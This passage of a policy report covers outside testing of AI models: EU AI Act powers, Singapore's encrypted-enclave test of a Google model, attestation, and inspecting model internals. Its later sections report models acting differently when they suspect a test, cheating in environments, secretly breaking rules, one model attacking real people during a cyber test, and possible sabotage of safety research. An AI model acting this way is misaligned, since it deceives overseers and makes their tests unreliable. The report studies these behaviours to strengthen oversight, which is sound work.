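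*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines both exemptions. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which wants more outside scrutiny of internal models. He argues that the exemption for scientific research is narrow, using a distinction from the EU's law on chemicals. Under that law, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year, while research aimed at products can run at full production scale. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not a model that a company uses to develop its next product. Pistillo admits that the analogy is imperfect, since scientific research can also be very large, as with the Large Hadron Collider.

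The exclusion for testing is a bigger obstacle for the Commission. The Commission could get around it by showing that the company was already using the model in its own work. Pistillo argues that such internal use can count as putting a model into service, which would end the exclusion. The Act's introductory text gives this some support. It exempts certain models that companies use purely for internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The Commission's own guidance, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), also denies those models the exemption for internal use. But the Act defines putting a system into service partly as supplying it for the company's own use *in the Union*. If staff in San Francisco use a model that nobody in the EU uses, the Commission would have to argue that the model's output is used in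 the EU, which would be hard to sustain if that output is a break-in outside the EU.

The Commission could instead start from a model that did reach European customers. Developers of such models must manage systemic risks over the model's whole life, and the Code extends this to development before release. The Commission could then ask whether the company had properly assessed the risk that the model would escape during tests. Bloomberg's sources described the possible case similarly, as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This looks like the Commission's better argument, but it works only if the models that escaped, or closely related ones, later went on sale in the EU.

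OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, before the Commission gained the power to fine companies under these rules on 2 August, so a court might also have to decide whether the fines apply to earlier conduct. The companies' replies to the Commission don't raise that problem because they were written after that date. The Commission may therefore find it easier to punish a company for a false reply than for the breach.

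### What compulsion adds

A voluntary disclosure can be selective without breaking any rule. For example, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, but not how close its private estimate was to that figure. If the Commission had requested the estimate under Article 91, repeating only the public statement would have been risky, because the Act penalises incomplete and misleading information as well as false information. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead, since negligence is enough.

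How well the fine deters lying depends on how likely a false statement is to be exposed. Suppose a company has a turnover of €20 billion, which makes the maximum fine €600 million. If it expects a 5% chance of exposure, the expected cost of lying is €30 million. Launching a major model a month earlier could be worth more than that. The fine will therefore do most to deter lies that many employees know about or that outside records could contradict.

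Repeated requests raise the chance that a false answer is exposed. A company that gives a false account of its monitoring this year has to keep later documents consistent with it, and each new report, audit or departing employee might reveal that it was false. If ten such occasions each have an independent 10% chance of exposing the company, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, which raises the expected fine in the example to about €390 million. The Commission can wait for such evidence because it can fine a company up to five years after the conduct. Each step in an investigation restarts that period, usually up to a limit of ten years. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of misleading information.

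The AI Office can also compare companies. If one developer reports that its agents tried to leave their test environment forty times in a year and a similar developer reports none, the second may have safer models, but it may also have poorer monitoring or a less honest report. The Commission can then ask about the difference. It can also compare OpenAI's own account of its monitoring with METR's published findings.

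A developer can avoid these demands by leaving the EU, but it would lose a market of about 450 million people. Developers probably answer the Commission's questions mainly to avoid losing that market. The Commission's own threat to withdraw a model is harder to judge, because withdrawal would also hurt European hospitals and businesses that depend on the model. The threat is more believable for a new model with few users than for one already built into hospital and business software.

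### What a law can't supply

The Commission can demand a model's weights, but its staff need the expertise to analyse them. Its safety unit has about 40 people, so it could easily receive more material than it can examine. A developer could comply fully by sending thousands of pages of logs and leaving the AI Office to find the important ones. The Act also requires developers to assess some things that even experts with unlimited access can't yet establish, such as whether a model has a hidden objective.

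The law is also weakest for models that aren't offered in Europe. The Commission had no more leverage than Britain over Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic didn't sell there. It could ask about such a model if the answer bore on the safety of one that Anthropic does sell in Europe, but the company's lawyers would probably contest the connection. Developers must also tell the Commission about any highly advanced model they are developing, which helps with models meant for Europe but won't reveal those a company has no plan to offer there.

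Washington could also forbid a developer to comply. As with a British law, the company would most likely obey the US government and accept the European fine. The Commission could then take the model off the European market, but it still wouldn't have tested it. It would at least know that the company had refused, and when, whereas under a voluntary arrangement a developer can simply not submit a model.

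The US government might object to much milder steps. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) that Washington might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests, as it had when the Commission tried to fine Google under another law. The Commission may therefore hesitate to use its full powers even where they clearly apply. It says it prefers dialogue with developers, which is sensible when staff are few, but a regulator that wanted to avoid a trade dispute would also be expected to prefer dialogue.

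### Could a smaller market copy it?

South Korea has come fairly close to the EU's power to demand access. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and applies to foreign companies whose AI affects Korean users. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country, and developers of models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, must assess and reduce risks. The science ministry can demand documents and inspect a company's premises when it suspects a violation. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a negligible sum for a frontier developer, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

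Korea could raise the fine to 3% of worldwide turnover, as the EU has done, but a small country can't make a company pay more than the company would lose by leaving. If a developer expects to earn $50 million from Korea over the next few years and has few assets there, it could leave and lose about $50 million instead of paying a $600 million fine. It would lose much less by leaving Kenya. A demand for the weights of an unreleased model would probably drive the developer out, while a request for existing documents might not.

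A small state would therefore do better to demand the documents the developer has already prepared for the Commission. The Commission generally can't pass on business secrets obtained in its proceedings, so the state would have to ask the developer directly, perhaps as a condition of a government contract. Sending a second copy would take the developer little effort. It would add some risk of a leak, which the developer could limit by letting officials read the documents on its premises. The EU's penalties would also give the state some protection against being misled. If the developer gave the state a different version, and the state and the Commission were able to compare the two, the developer would have to explain to the Commission which one was true.

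## Singapore's test of a Google model inside encrypted hardware

A state too small to demand a developer's weights may still get to test them if the developer is confident that nobody can copy them. In the summer of 2026, Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave. The partners designed the set-up so that Google couldn't read the institute's questions and the institute couldn't copy the model. AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute), a nonprofit headed by Miles Brundage, ran a similar test with different questions. Google DeepMind announced both tests on 27 August in a post, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026).

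### Why both sides have something to hide

A tester normally sends questions through the developer's interface. The developer's computers have to read each question to answer it, so the developer can keep a copy. Some developers offer not to store anything, but Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, doubt that an outside evaluator could verify such a promise. They cite ARC-AGI, a benchmark whose creators tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully secret one.

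Test questions that leak into a model's training data can ruin a test even if nobody intends to cheat, because the model may do well by remembering them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the pilot's technical report, cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models, and a finding that leaked questions inflate the scores of larger models more.

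A developer could also deliberately use the questions to pass later tests. Suppose Singapore has 500 questions designed to make a model stir up hatred between the country's ethnic groups. A developer that had seen them could train its model to refuse those 500, and the model might pass next year's test while still answering similar questions that were not on it. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software recognised the official American emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. They suspect that Volkswagen could not have detected the test so precisely if it had known less about the procedure. Some questions, such as those about hacking, are also dangerous if malicious people obtain them, whatever the developer does.

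The tester could avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but the developer would then have to hand over the weights. Training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars or more, and a thief with a copy of the weights could remove the safeguards and use the model indefinitely. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator frontier weights just to keep a benchmark secret. Since most testing is voluntary, the tester usually gives up the benchmark's secrecy instead.

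### How an enclave shows what it is running

A secure enclave depends on a secret number that the manufacturer burns into the chip. The chip uses this number to derive a private key, which it never reveals, and a matching public key. The chip can sign a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The manufacturer publishes certificates for its chips' public keys. An official in Singapore can therefore tell whether a signature came from a real Intel processor in a distant data centre or from a program imitating one.

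When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in working memory. The chip destroys this key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk. The tools that administrators normally use to pause and inspect a program don't work in an enclave, according to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*.

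Encryption alone would do little to keep Singapore's questions from Google, because the program inside the enclave might itself send them there. Singapore also needs to check which program is running, which it can do by remote attestation, where the chip signs a statement about the software it is running. The procedure has five steps.

1. As the machine starts up, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before launching it. The layers run from the firmware through the operating system to the program that carries out the test. If anyone changes a single line in one of them, its hash changes.
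2. The tester sends the enclave a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs a report that contains the hashes, the random number and a new public key that the enclave has generated for this session.
4. The tester checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, checks the random number, and compares the hashes with the values it expected.
5. If everything matches, the tester encrypts its questions so that only this enclave can read them, and sends them.

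Without the random number, a dishonest operator could save the enclave's report, change the software, and then show the tester the old report. The session key prevents the operator from showing a genuine report from one machine while receiving the questions on another.

The tester also has to know which hashes to expect. If the software's source code is public and anyone who builds it gets exactly the same file (a "reproducible build"), the tester can build it and compute the hash. A tester without the staff to do this can rely on somebody else's build, and a single honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution. Without reproducible builds, a tester can tell that the software hasn't changed since an earlier check, but not what it does.

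Outsiders can't rebuild the lowest layer, the chip's firmware, because its code is secret, so they have to trust the manufacturer. Trask and colleagues point out that this firmware is the same for every customer, so a cloud operator can't use a special version against one victim.

### Letting two strangers share one machine

Enclaves were designed for a customer who doesn't trust the company renting out the computer. A model test poses a harder problem because two users of the same computer also distrust each other.

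Computer scientists illustrate the solution with the example of two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that takes both balances, outputs only the name of the richer one and deletes everything else. Each millionaire uses attestation to check that the enclave is running that program, then sends in their balance.

This works because both millionaires can read the whole program. Google, however, regards the code that runs Gemini as a trade secret, and a tester may want to hide how it grades answers. Trask and colleagues propose that each side redact the sensitive parts of its code. The enclave would guarantee that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers, none of which can send data over a network. The tester would not learn how Gemini works, but would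 know that the hidden code could not leak the test questions.

### The pilot, step by step

The partners used PySyft, a program by the nonprofit OpenMined that manages such exchanges. One party rents the enclave and can switch it off, but has no other special control over it. Both parties then request the enclave's signed hashes. If they need to make their code work together, they can exchange mock versions of the model and the questions for testing. Each party uploads its real material and code, reads what the other has submitted (apart from the blacked-out parts), and approves it. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved, and it sends the results only to recipients the parties chose in advance.

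The test ran on a single NVIDIA H100, an AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, in Google's cloud. The host machine's Intel processor had Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine (a computer simulated in software on a larger one).

AVERI went first, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. It used questions from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry body MLCommons. No model had ever processed these questions, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and hate speech. Singapore's institute then used its own private questions to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular.

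Google saw neither the questions nor the model's answers. AVERI decrypted and graded its own set, then gave Google a confidential report with written findings and a few figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The partners published the method but no safety score for Gemini. Trask and colleagues do not say whether Singapore also gave Google a report. Brundage said AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free use of models from Google DeepMind and several other developers.

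Google took a limited risk with its choice of model. It describes Flash-Lite as the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family, and Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* lists a preview version from more than a year before the pilot. The partners call the model "frontier class", which somewhat overstates its standing in August 2026. Still, the pilot was new in using a model whose weights were a real commercial secret.

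In 2024, Britain's institute, Anthropic and OpenMined held a rehearsal using GPT-2 and five rows from a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio, neither of which was secret. They rented an enclave with an AMD processor and an H100 from Microsoft. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. The researcher could see the model's whole design, which didn't matter for GPT-2 but would have been unacceptable to Google.

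### What the encryption costs

Trask and colleagues put the loss of computing speed at under 5%, a figure from a 2023 publication by NVIDIA, which makes the chip. They did not report a measurement from the pilot.

Independent measurements on the same chip vary. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that an H100 processed 4 to 8% less text with encryption on, and that the loss shrank when the chip handled more requests at once. But *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), a study of the pilot's combination of chip and processor, found losses of 11.5 to 20.2% when many users sent requests at once.

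Measurements of the slowdown on newer chips vary widely. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a performance loss of only 1 to 3% on NVIDIA's B200 with well-configured software, and 30 to 40% with standard settings. Phala, which sells confidential computing, measured 13 to 22% on the still faster B300. The AI chip itself computes at full speed in an enclave. The slowdown comes from encrypting the data that passes between it and other chips, so it varies with the amount of that traffic, which depends on the software and the task.

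A government running a test can afford any of these losses. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Britain's hardest range cost $168. A 20% loss of speed would make such a run take a quarter longer and add about $42.

Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, and they would like checking an enclave to become as simple as looking for the padlock in a web browser. Standard procedures might help. The American institute, CAISI, agreed in March 2026 to research confidential testing with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). Until standard procedures exist, a small institute needs lawyers and security engineers for each new test, and they may be harder to find than the computing time.

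### What the pilot proved

The pilot showed that a developer and a government institute, each with a real secret, could agree on a test and run it without either giving the other its secret in readable form. Singapore can probably reuse its questions, which matters because the institute may have spent months writing them.

The chip's signature covered the software in the enclave, but AVERI's staff graded the answers afterwards. Anyone relying on the grades would have to trust AVERI as they would any other auditor. Without that trust, an official in Nairobi would learn only that a test had taken place, not how Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite performed. The test also did not prove that the model is safe.

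Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Singapore's institute found the error in its mathematics test of November 2024 only by exchanging code and logs with its partners. Google could not have pointed out such an error in a test it wasn't allowed to see. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge this objection and quote Anthropic's remark after an early audit that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. They answer that giving evaluators more information about the model would bring many of the same benefits, and that independence is worth some duplicated work. That seems right when the developer has an interest in the result. Singapore could still have another government's institute check its grading.

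The pilot most directly tested Google's claim that it "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, acknowledge three weaknesses in the evidence for this claim.

The original plan was to run Gemini using only functions from public libraries, so that the enclave could check the hidden code against the approved list. This required too much engineering work, so some of Google's proprietary code ran without outside inspection or restriction by the enclave. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Nothing suggests that this code copied the questions, but the guarantee against copying did not cover it.

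The operating system in the enclave was also not reproducible. Google publishes its source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated Google's build process. But each build includes a private signing key, so nobody outside Google can produce the same file and compare.

Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, so testers relied partly on Google to tell them whether its machine was running the agreed software.

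### When the cloud operator owns the model

Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud operator and the chip maker would have to collude to break an enclave, so a user who thinks this unlikely can have very high confidence in the result. The argument is quite convincing for a hospital that rents a computer from Google to analyse scans, because Google has little to gain from the scans and a lot to lose if it is caught taking them.

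In the pilot, Google both owned the model under test and operated the machine, so the testers needed to hide their questions from the machine's operator. Intel and NVIDIA made the chips, so Google could not simply read the questions from memory. But Google had supplied the unexamined code, built the operating system and run the attestation service. If any of these had contained a deliberate flaw, Google could have read the questions without the chip makers' help.

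France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, is sceptical of enclaves in this situation. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) concludes that the technology is a useful additional layer of defence but not secure enough against a targeted attack by a hostile administrator. It advises users who distrust a cloud operator to choose another one, or to use their own hardware in a place they control. Chip makers explicitly exclude physical attacks from the security guarantees for their enclaves, and a cloud operator has physical access to its machines. They also exclude attacks through their own supply chains, including attacks by states.

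In October 2025, ten months before the pilot, ANSSI found that no cloud service let customers verify the whole start-up sequence of an encrypted virtual machine. The operator usually supplies some of the early software, and customers often can't inspect it. Google's system has published source code and expected hashes, which addresses part of the problem, but part remains because nobody else can reproduce the build. Enclaves can also fail through ordinary mistakes. Trail of Bits, a security firm, found 28 problems, eight of them serious, when it examined an enclave service for WhatsApp (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). One was that the system loaded some settings after computing the hash, so an insider could have changed its behaviour without changing the hash.

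None of this makes it likely that Google read Singapore's questions, because it would have risked a scandal to learn the contents of a small test of an old model. The incentive would be stronger if the test decided whether Google could sell its newest model to a government. Google, Intel and NVIDIA are also American companies, so the US government could try to compel them to cooperate. It would be very unlikely to do that for questions about harmful content in Singapore, but it might for a test set that revealed what a foreign government knew about hacking.

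Singapore could house the machine instead, which would make the testers' questions much safer but expose Google's weights to the risk of a physical attack. Google would lose far more from a leak than Singapore would, because an institute can write new questions but a developer can't take back a stolen model. A data centre belonging to neither side might suit both better, as in the 2024 rehearsal, when Microsoft supplied the machine and neither Britain's institute nor Anthropic controlled it. Both sides would have to trust the data centre's owner, but the owner would have no stake in the test result.

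Singapore could also look for evidence of a leak by including some questions with invented names and facts that appear nowhere else, and later checking whether new Gemini models recognise them. This might reveal that the questions had got into Google's training data, but not that somebody at Google had read them and quietly adjusted the model.

### Were these the weights the public uses?

The enclave gave testers no independent evidence that Google had loaded the same weights it uses to serve customers. Trask and colleagues describe how Google streamed the weights into the machine, but they don't describe any comparison with the model available to the public. Britain's institute has the same problem with the models it tests before release.

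Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer may be tempted to submit a very safe model for testing and release a more helpful one. They suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it. A hash of the weights would work, and the enclave could sign it along with the results. The developer would still have to show that its public service runs weights with the same hash. This is harder because the service runs on many machines that the tester never sees.

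### Results that anyone can check

The pilot's evidence went to the testers and, in part, to Google. Researchers at Cambridge had already built a system that would let outsiders check a result too, described in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025). An auditor and a regulator first agree on the questions and the grading code. The auditor then loads these into an enclave, and the developer loads the model. Unlike in the pilot, the grading also takes place inside the enclave. The enclave outputs a single score and signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the code. The statement goes into a public log.

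Anyone can then check the signature, including an official in Nairobi who has never dealt with the auditor. The official can learn what score the model got on the test, and the hashes that identify both, without seeing the questions or the weights. If the developer also runs its public service in enclaves, users can check that their answers come from the audited model.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic content. They ran it in Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no AI chips, so they had to use ordinary processors and a compressed version of the model. The table compares the model in the enclave with the same compressed model on ordinary machines and with the uncompressed model on an AI chip.

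| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | AI chip, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The audit ran only about 10% slower inside the enclave than on the same four cores outside it, but the enclave more than doubled the cost because the machine needed extra cores to host it. The lack of an AI chip raised the cost far more, and together the two made the audit about 48 times as expensive as an ordinary run on an AI chip. Later measurements on the H100 suggest that most of this extra cost would disappear on newer hardware.

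Compression is more of a problem because it lowered the general-knowledge score by more than seven points. A regulator that audits a compressed model gets only approximate information about the original. The system can sign a statement that one model is a compressed version of another, but the statement doesn't show that the two behave alike on dangerous questions.

The prototype also concentrates trust in Amazon, which designs the Nitro hardware and runs the cloud, so it could compromise the audit without another company's help. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' enclaves, so that readers can choose which signature to believe. This makes the score harder to fake but the weights and questions easier to steal. If each of two enclaves has an independent 10% chance of being insecure, the chance that an attacker can fake the same score on both is 0.1 × 0.1,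 or 1%. An attacker can steal the weights or the questions by breaking either enclave, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. A public test of a model whose weights are already available could easily use several enclaves, but Google would probably prefer to use one.

A public log would also help against selective reporting if every run had to appear in it. Trask and colleagues mention a developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on a popular ranking site and then published the best one. MINT Research identifies the developer as Meta, which did this before releasing Llama 4. Even with a genuine signature on the winning score, readers would have needed to see the other 26 scores.

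### Models that need many chips

Flash-Lite fit on one H100, but the largest models need several. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 H100s just to hold its 1,000 gigabytes of weights. Each chip has to prove that it is genuine and encrypt everything it sends to the others.

By June 2026, enclaves could span several AI chips, which was not possible when Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test in which Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran GLM-5.1 on eight NVIDIA H200 chips. GLM-5.1 is an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters. Encryption slowed the model by 6.7% in ordinary use and by about a third when the testers also read its internal signals. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave, so they have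 an interest in reporting a low figure, but 6.7% is close to what Chrapek and colleagues found on a single chip.

GLM-5.1's weights are public, so this was a test of speed and compatibility, much as the 2024 rehearsal was a test of procedure. No developer has yet put the secret weights of a model this large into an enclave for an outside tester. Trask and colleagues say their next step is clusters of connected machines. A cluster might leak secrets in new ways, because someone watching the timing of the encrypted traffic between chips may be able to infer something about the model's design. They listed this as an open research problem in 2024. The code may be a bigger obstacle than the hardware, since Google found it too much work to make even its cheapest model's code fully checkable, and the software that splits a larger model across many machines is more complicated.

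An agent being tested might tamper with its own weights or test environment. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could contain such a model, because the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. This would require the enclave to keep measuring itself while it runs. ANSSI points out that the usual hash covers what the machine loads at the start, and that software can add to memory afterwards without changing the hash. Cutting off the network is a simpler precaution, and it would have prevented the attacks on outsiders during Britain's cyber test in July 2026. But an agent test needs tools, simulated networks and monitoring, all of which would have to fit inside the enclave without revealing the questions to the developer.

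## Inspecting a model's internals and records inside encrypted hardware

Singapore's institute used an enclave to protect its questions while it collected a model's answers. But answers alone can't establish that a model lacks something, such as a hidden objective, because a model that hides its objective during tests gives the same answers as a model that has none.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If the tests would expose such a model 90% of the time, a clean record lowers the official's estimate to about 1%, since 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.011. If they would expose it only half the time, the estimate falls to about 5%. If such a model always behaves well in tests, the estimate stays at 10%, however many tests the tester runs. The official can't tell from the clean record which of these cases applies.

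### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) apply this problem to regulation in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. Their argument has four premises.

1. Governments increasingly want evidence that advanced models have no hidden objectives, will stay under human control and can't cause a catastrophe.
2. The evidence they accept consists mostly of behavioural tests and developers' documents.
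3. Good behaviour in tests can't show that a model lacks a property it could hide.
4. Evidence from inside the model might help to show this, but independent verifiers rarely have the access to collect it, and the methods are not yet mature enough to do the job alone.

They conclude that laws should state how little behavioural tests prove about such claims, and that developers who already give testers early access should also let them examine a model's internals. Their term "audit gap" means the difference between the access that a law's evidence requires and the access verifiers have. The table shows which kinds of evidence they think each type of claim needs.

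| Claim | Behavioural tests | Internal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or robustness stays within set limits | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has a certain capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

"Insufficient" here means insufficient to confirm the claim, since one clear case of deception would still refute it.

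The premise about what governments want is the weakest. To support it, Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 legal and policy instruments. Seventeen are laws, standards and guidelines from 13 jurisdictions, and the other four are comparisons, including a Californian bill that never became law. They rated the instruments by whether an independent verifier could check what each one presupposes. Sixteen got amber, meaning that a verifier with structured access could check this in part. Three got red, including California's AI transparency law, SB-53. Singapore's testing framework, AI Verify, came closest to green, because tests can show most of what it calls for. A UN resolution got no rating.

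These ratings are only a rough guide. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 instruments against the legal texts, and their discussion mentions four red ratings, but their table has three. They also had to infer some of the demands. As they describe it, SB-53 requires developers to publish a report on how they assessed catastrophic risks and to disclose critical incidents within 15 days. They argue that the report means little without proof that the model has no hidden objective, but they accept that a company can comply without such proof. Their ratings also reflect the access that testers had in 2024 and 2025, before METR and Apollo Research got their current agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

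### Models that suspect a test

The premise about behaviour is much stronger, and recent models have made it more pressing. On 2 December 2026, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Some of these properties are weakening faster than the institute had expected, according to the technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026). In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

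A model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same either way, so researchers have to change the suspicion to find out whether it matters. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes such an experiment with OpenAI's o3. When researchers deleted the parts of the model's written reasoning that mentioned a possible test, its rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. A tester who saw only the unedited result would have underestimated the rate without those passages by almost half. When researchers inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

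A cruder version of the experiment needs no special access. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line announcing a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had hardly any effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The result is tentative and comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, but any government with access to the public model could repeat the experiment.

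Developers know more about evaluation awareness than they publish. At Anthropic, a reviewer with tools for reading the model's internals examines the audit transcripts, and a second model scores the findings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the score indicated that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. The figure for the slightly earlier Opus 5.5 was 36%. But Anthropic said little or nothing about whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, so an outsider doesn't know how far to adjust the audit's conclusions. The 43% isn't comparable with AISI's 96%, which counts every run in which the model raised the possibility that it was being tested.

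A model's belief that it is being tested weakens good results as evidence more than bad ones. In AISI's July 2026 accident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people during a cyber test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later re-created the episode in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

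A realistic test can still miss a cautious model. In an earlier study of whether models sabotage safety research, AISI acknowledged that its method might not catch a sophisticated model that sabotages research only when confident of success.

### What testers can see inside a model

As a model processes text, each layer turns every word fragment into a list of numbers, often several thousand, and passes the list to the next layer. These numbers, called activations, can contain information that never appears in the model's answer or written reasoning.

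A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in activations. Researchers might collect a thousand honest answers and a thousand deceptive ones and record the activations *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ for each. They then search for weights *w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ that make the sum

*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

high for the deceptive answers and low for the honest ones. To check a new answer, a tester computes this sum and sees whether it exceeds a chosen threshold. This takes very little computing compared with running the model.

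A probe can show that a pattern in the activations accompanies deception, but not that the pattern causes it. Steering tests for a cause by changing the activations. Researchers average the activations over prompts that look like tests, then subtract the average over prompts that look like real work. The result is a list of numbers that roughly represents "this is a test". If they subtract it from the activations while the model is running, the model should act more as if the situation were real. A related method, activation patching, replaces the activations at one point in the model with those from a different prompt to find which parts of the model a behaviour depends on.

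Probes have done very well in laboratory trials. Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. When the probes were given a randomly chosen pair of answers, one deceptive and one honest, they scored the deceptive one higher 96% to 99.9% of the time.

A 1% false-alarm rate can still mean that most alarms are false when deception is rare. Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive. The probe would catch at least 95 of them, but it would also flag about 999 honest answers, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. An alarm would therefore be poor evidence that a particular answer was a lie, but the probe would still be very useful to an auditor, who could read about 1,100 answers instead of 100,000.

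The researchers in such trials also know which answers are deceptive because they set up the situations, whereas nobody has labelled examples of an unknown hidden objective. A probe trained on one kind of lie, such as concealing a forbidden trade, may miss a model that deliberately does poor work on safety research.

In another experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite, several teams tried to discover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Teams with access to the data and interpretability tools (methods for reading a model's internals) did much better than a team without access to the data. The result supports deeper access, but it can't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the data.

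Anthropic has used both probes and steering on commercial models. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview found signs in 6.5% of cases that the model was aware of being tested but did not say so. The model mentioned such awareness in only 0.8% of cases, so a tester reading only its written reasoning would have missed most of them. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of this awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

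Outsiders can't repeat this work through an ordinary interface. Apollo Research wants developers to give outside evaluators the same kinds of access that their own staff used, including access to models whose awareness of being tested has been reduced. Apollo sells these evaluations, so it would benefit, but the request is sensible because a government can hardly check a claim based on activations without seeing any. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described outsiders' access to internals as "highly limited". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure audit infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has put in place.

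### Pour Demain's trial

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) covers how outsiders could examine a model's internals securely. A year later, Tlaie put this into practice in Pour Demain's enclave trial of GLM-5.1, reading the model's activations with vllm-lens, a free tool from Britain's AISI.

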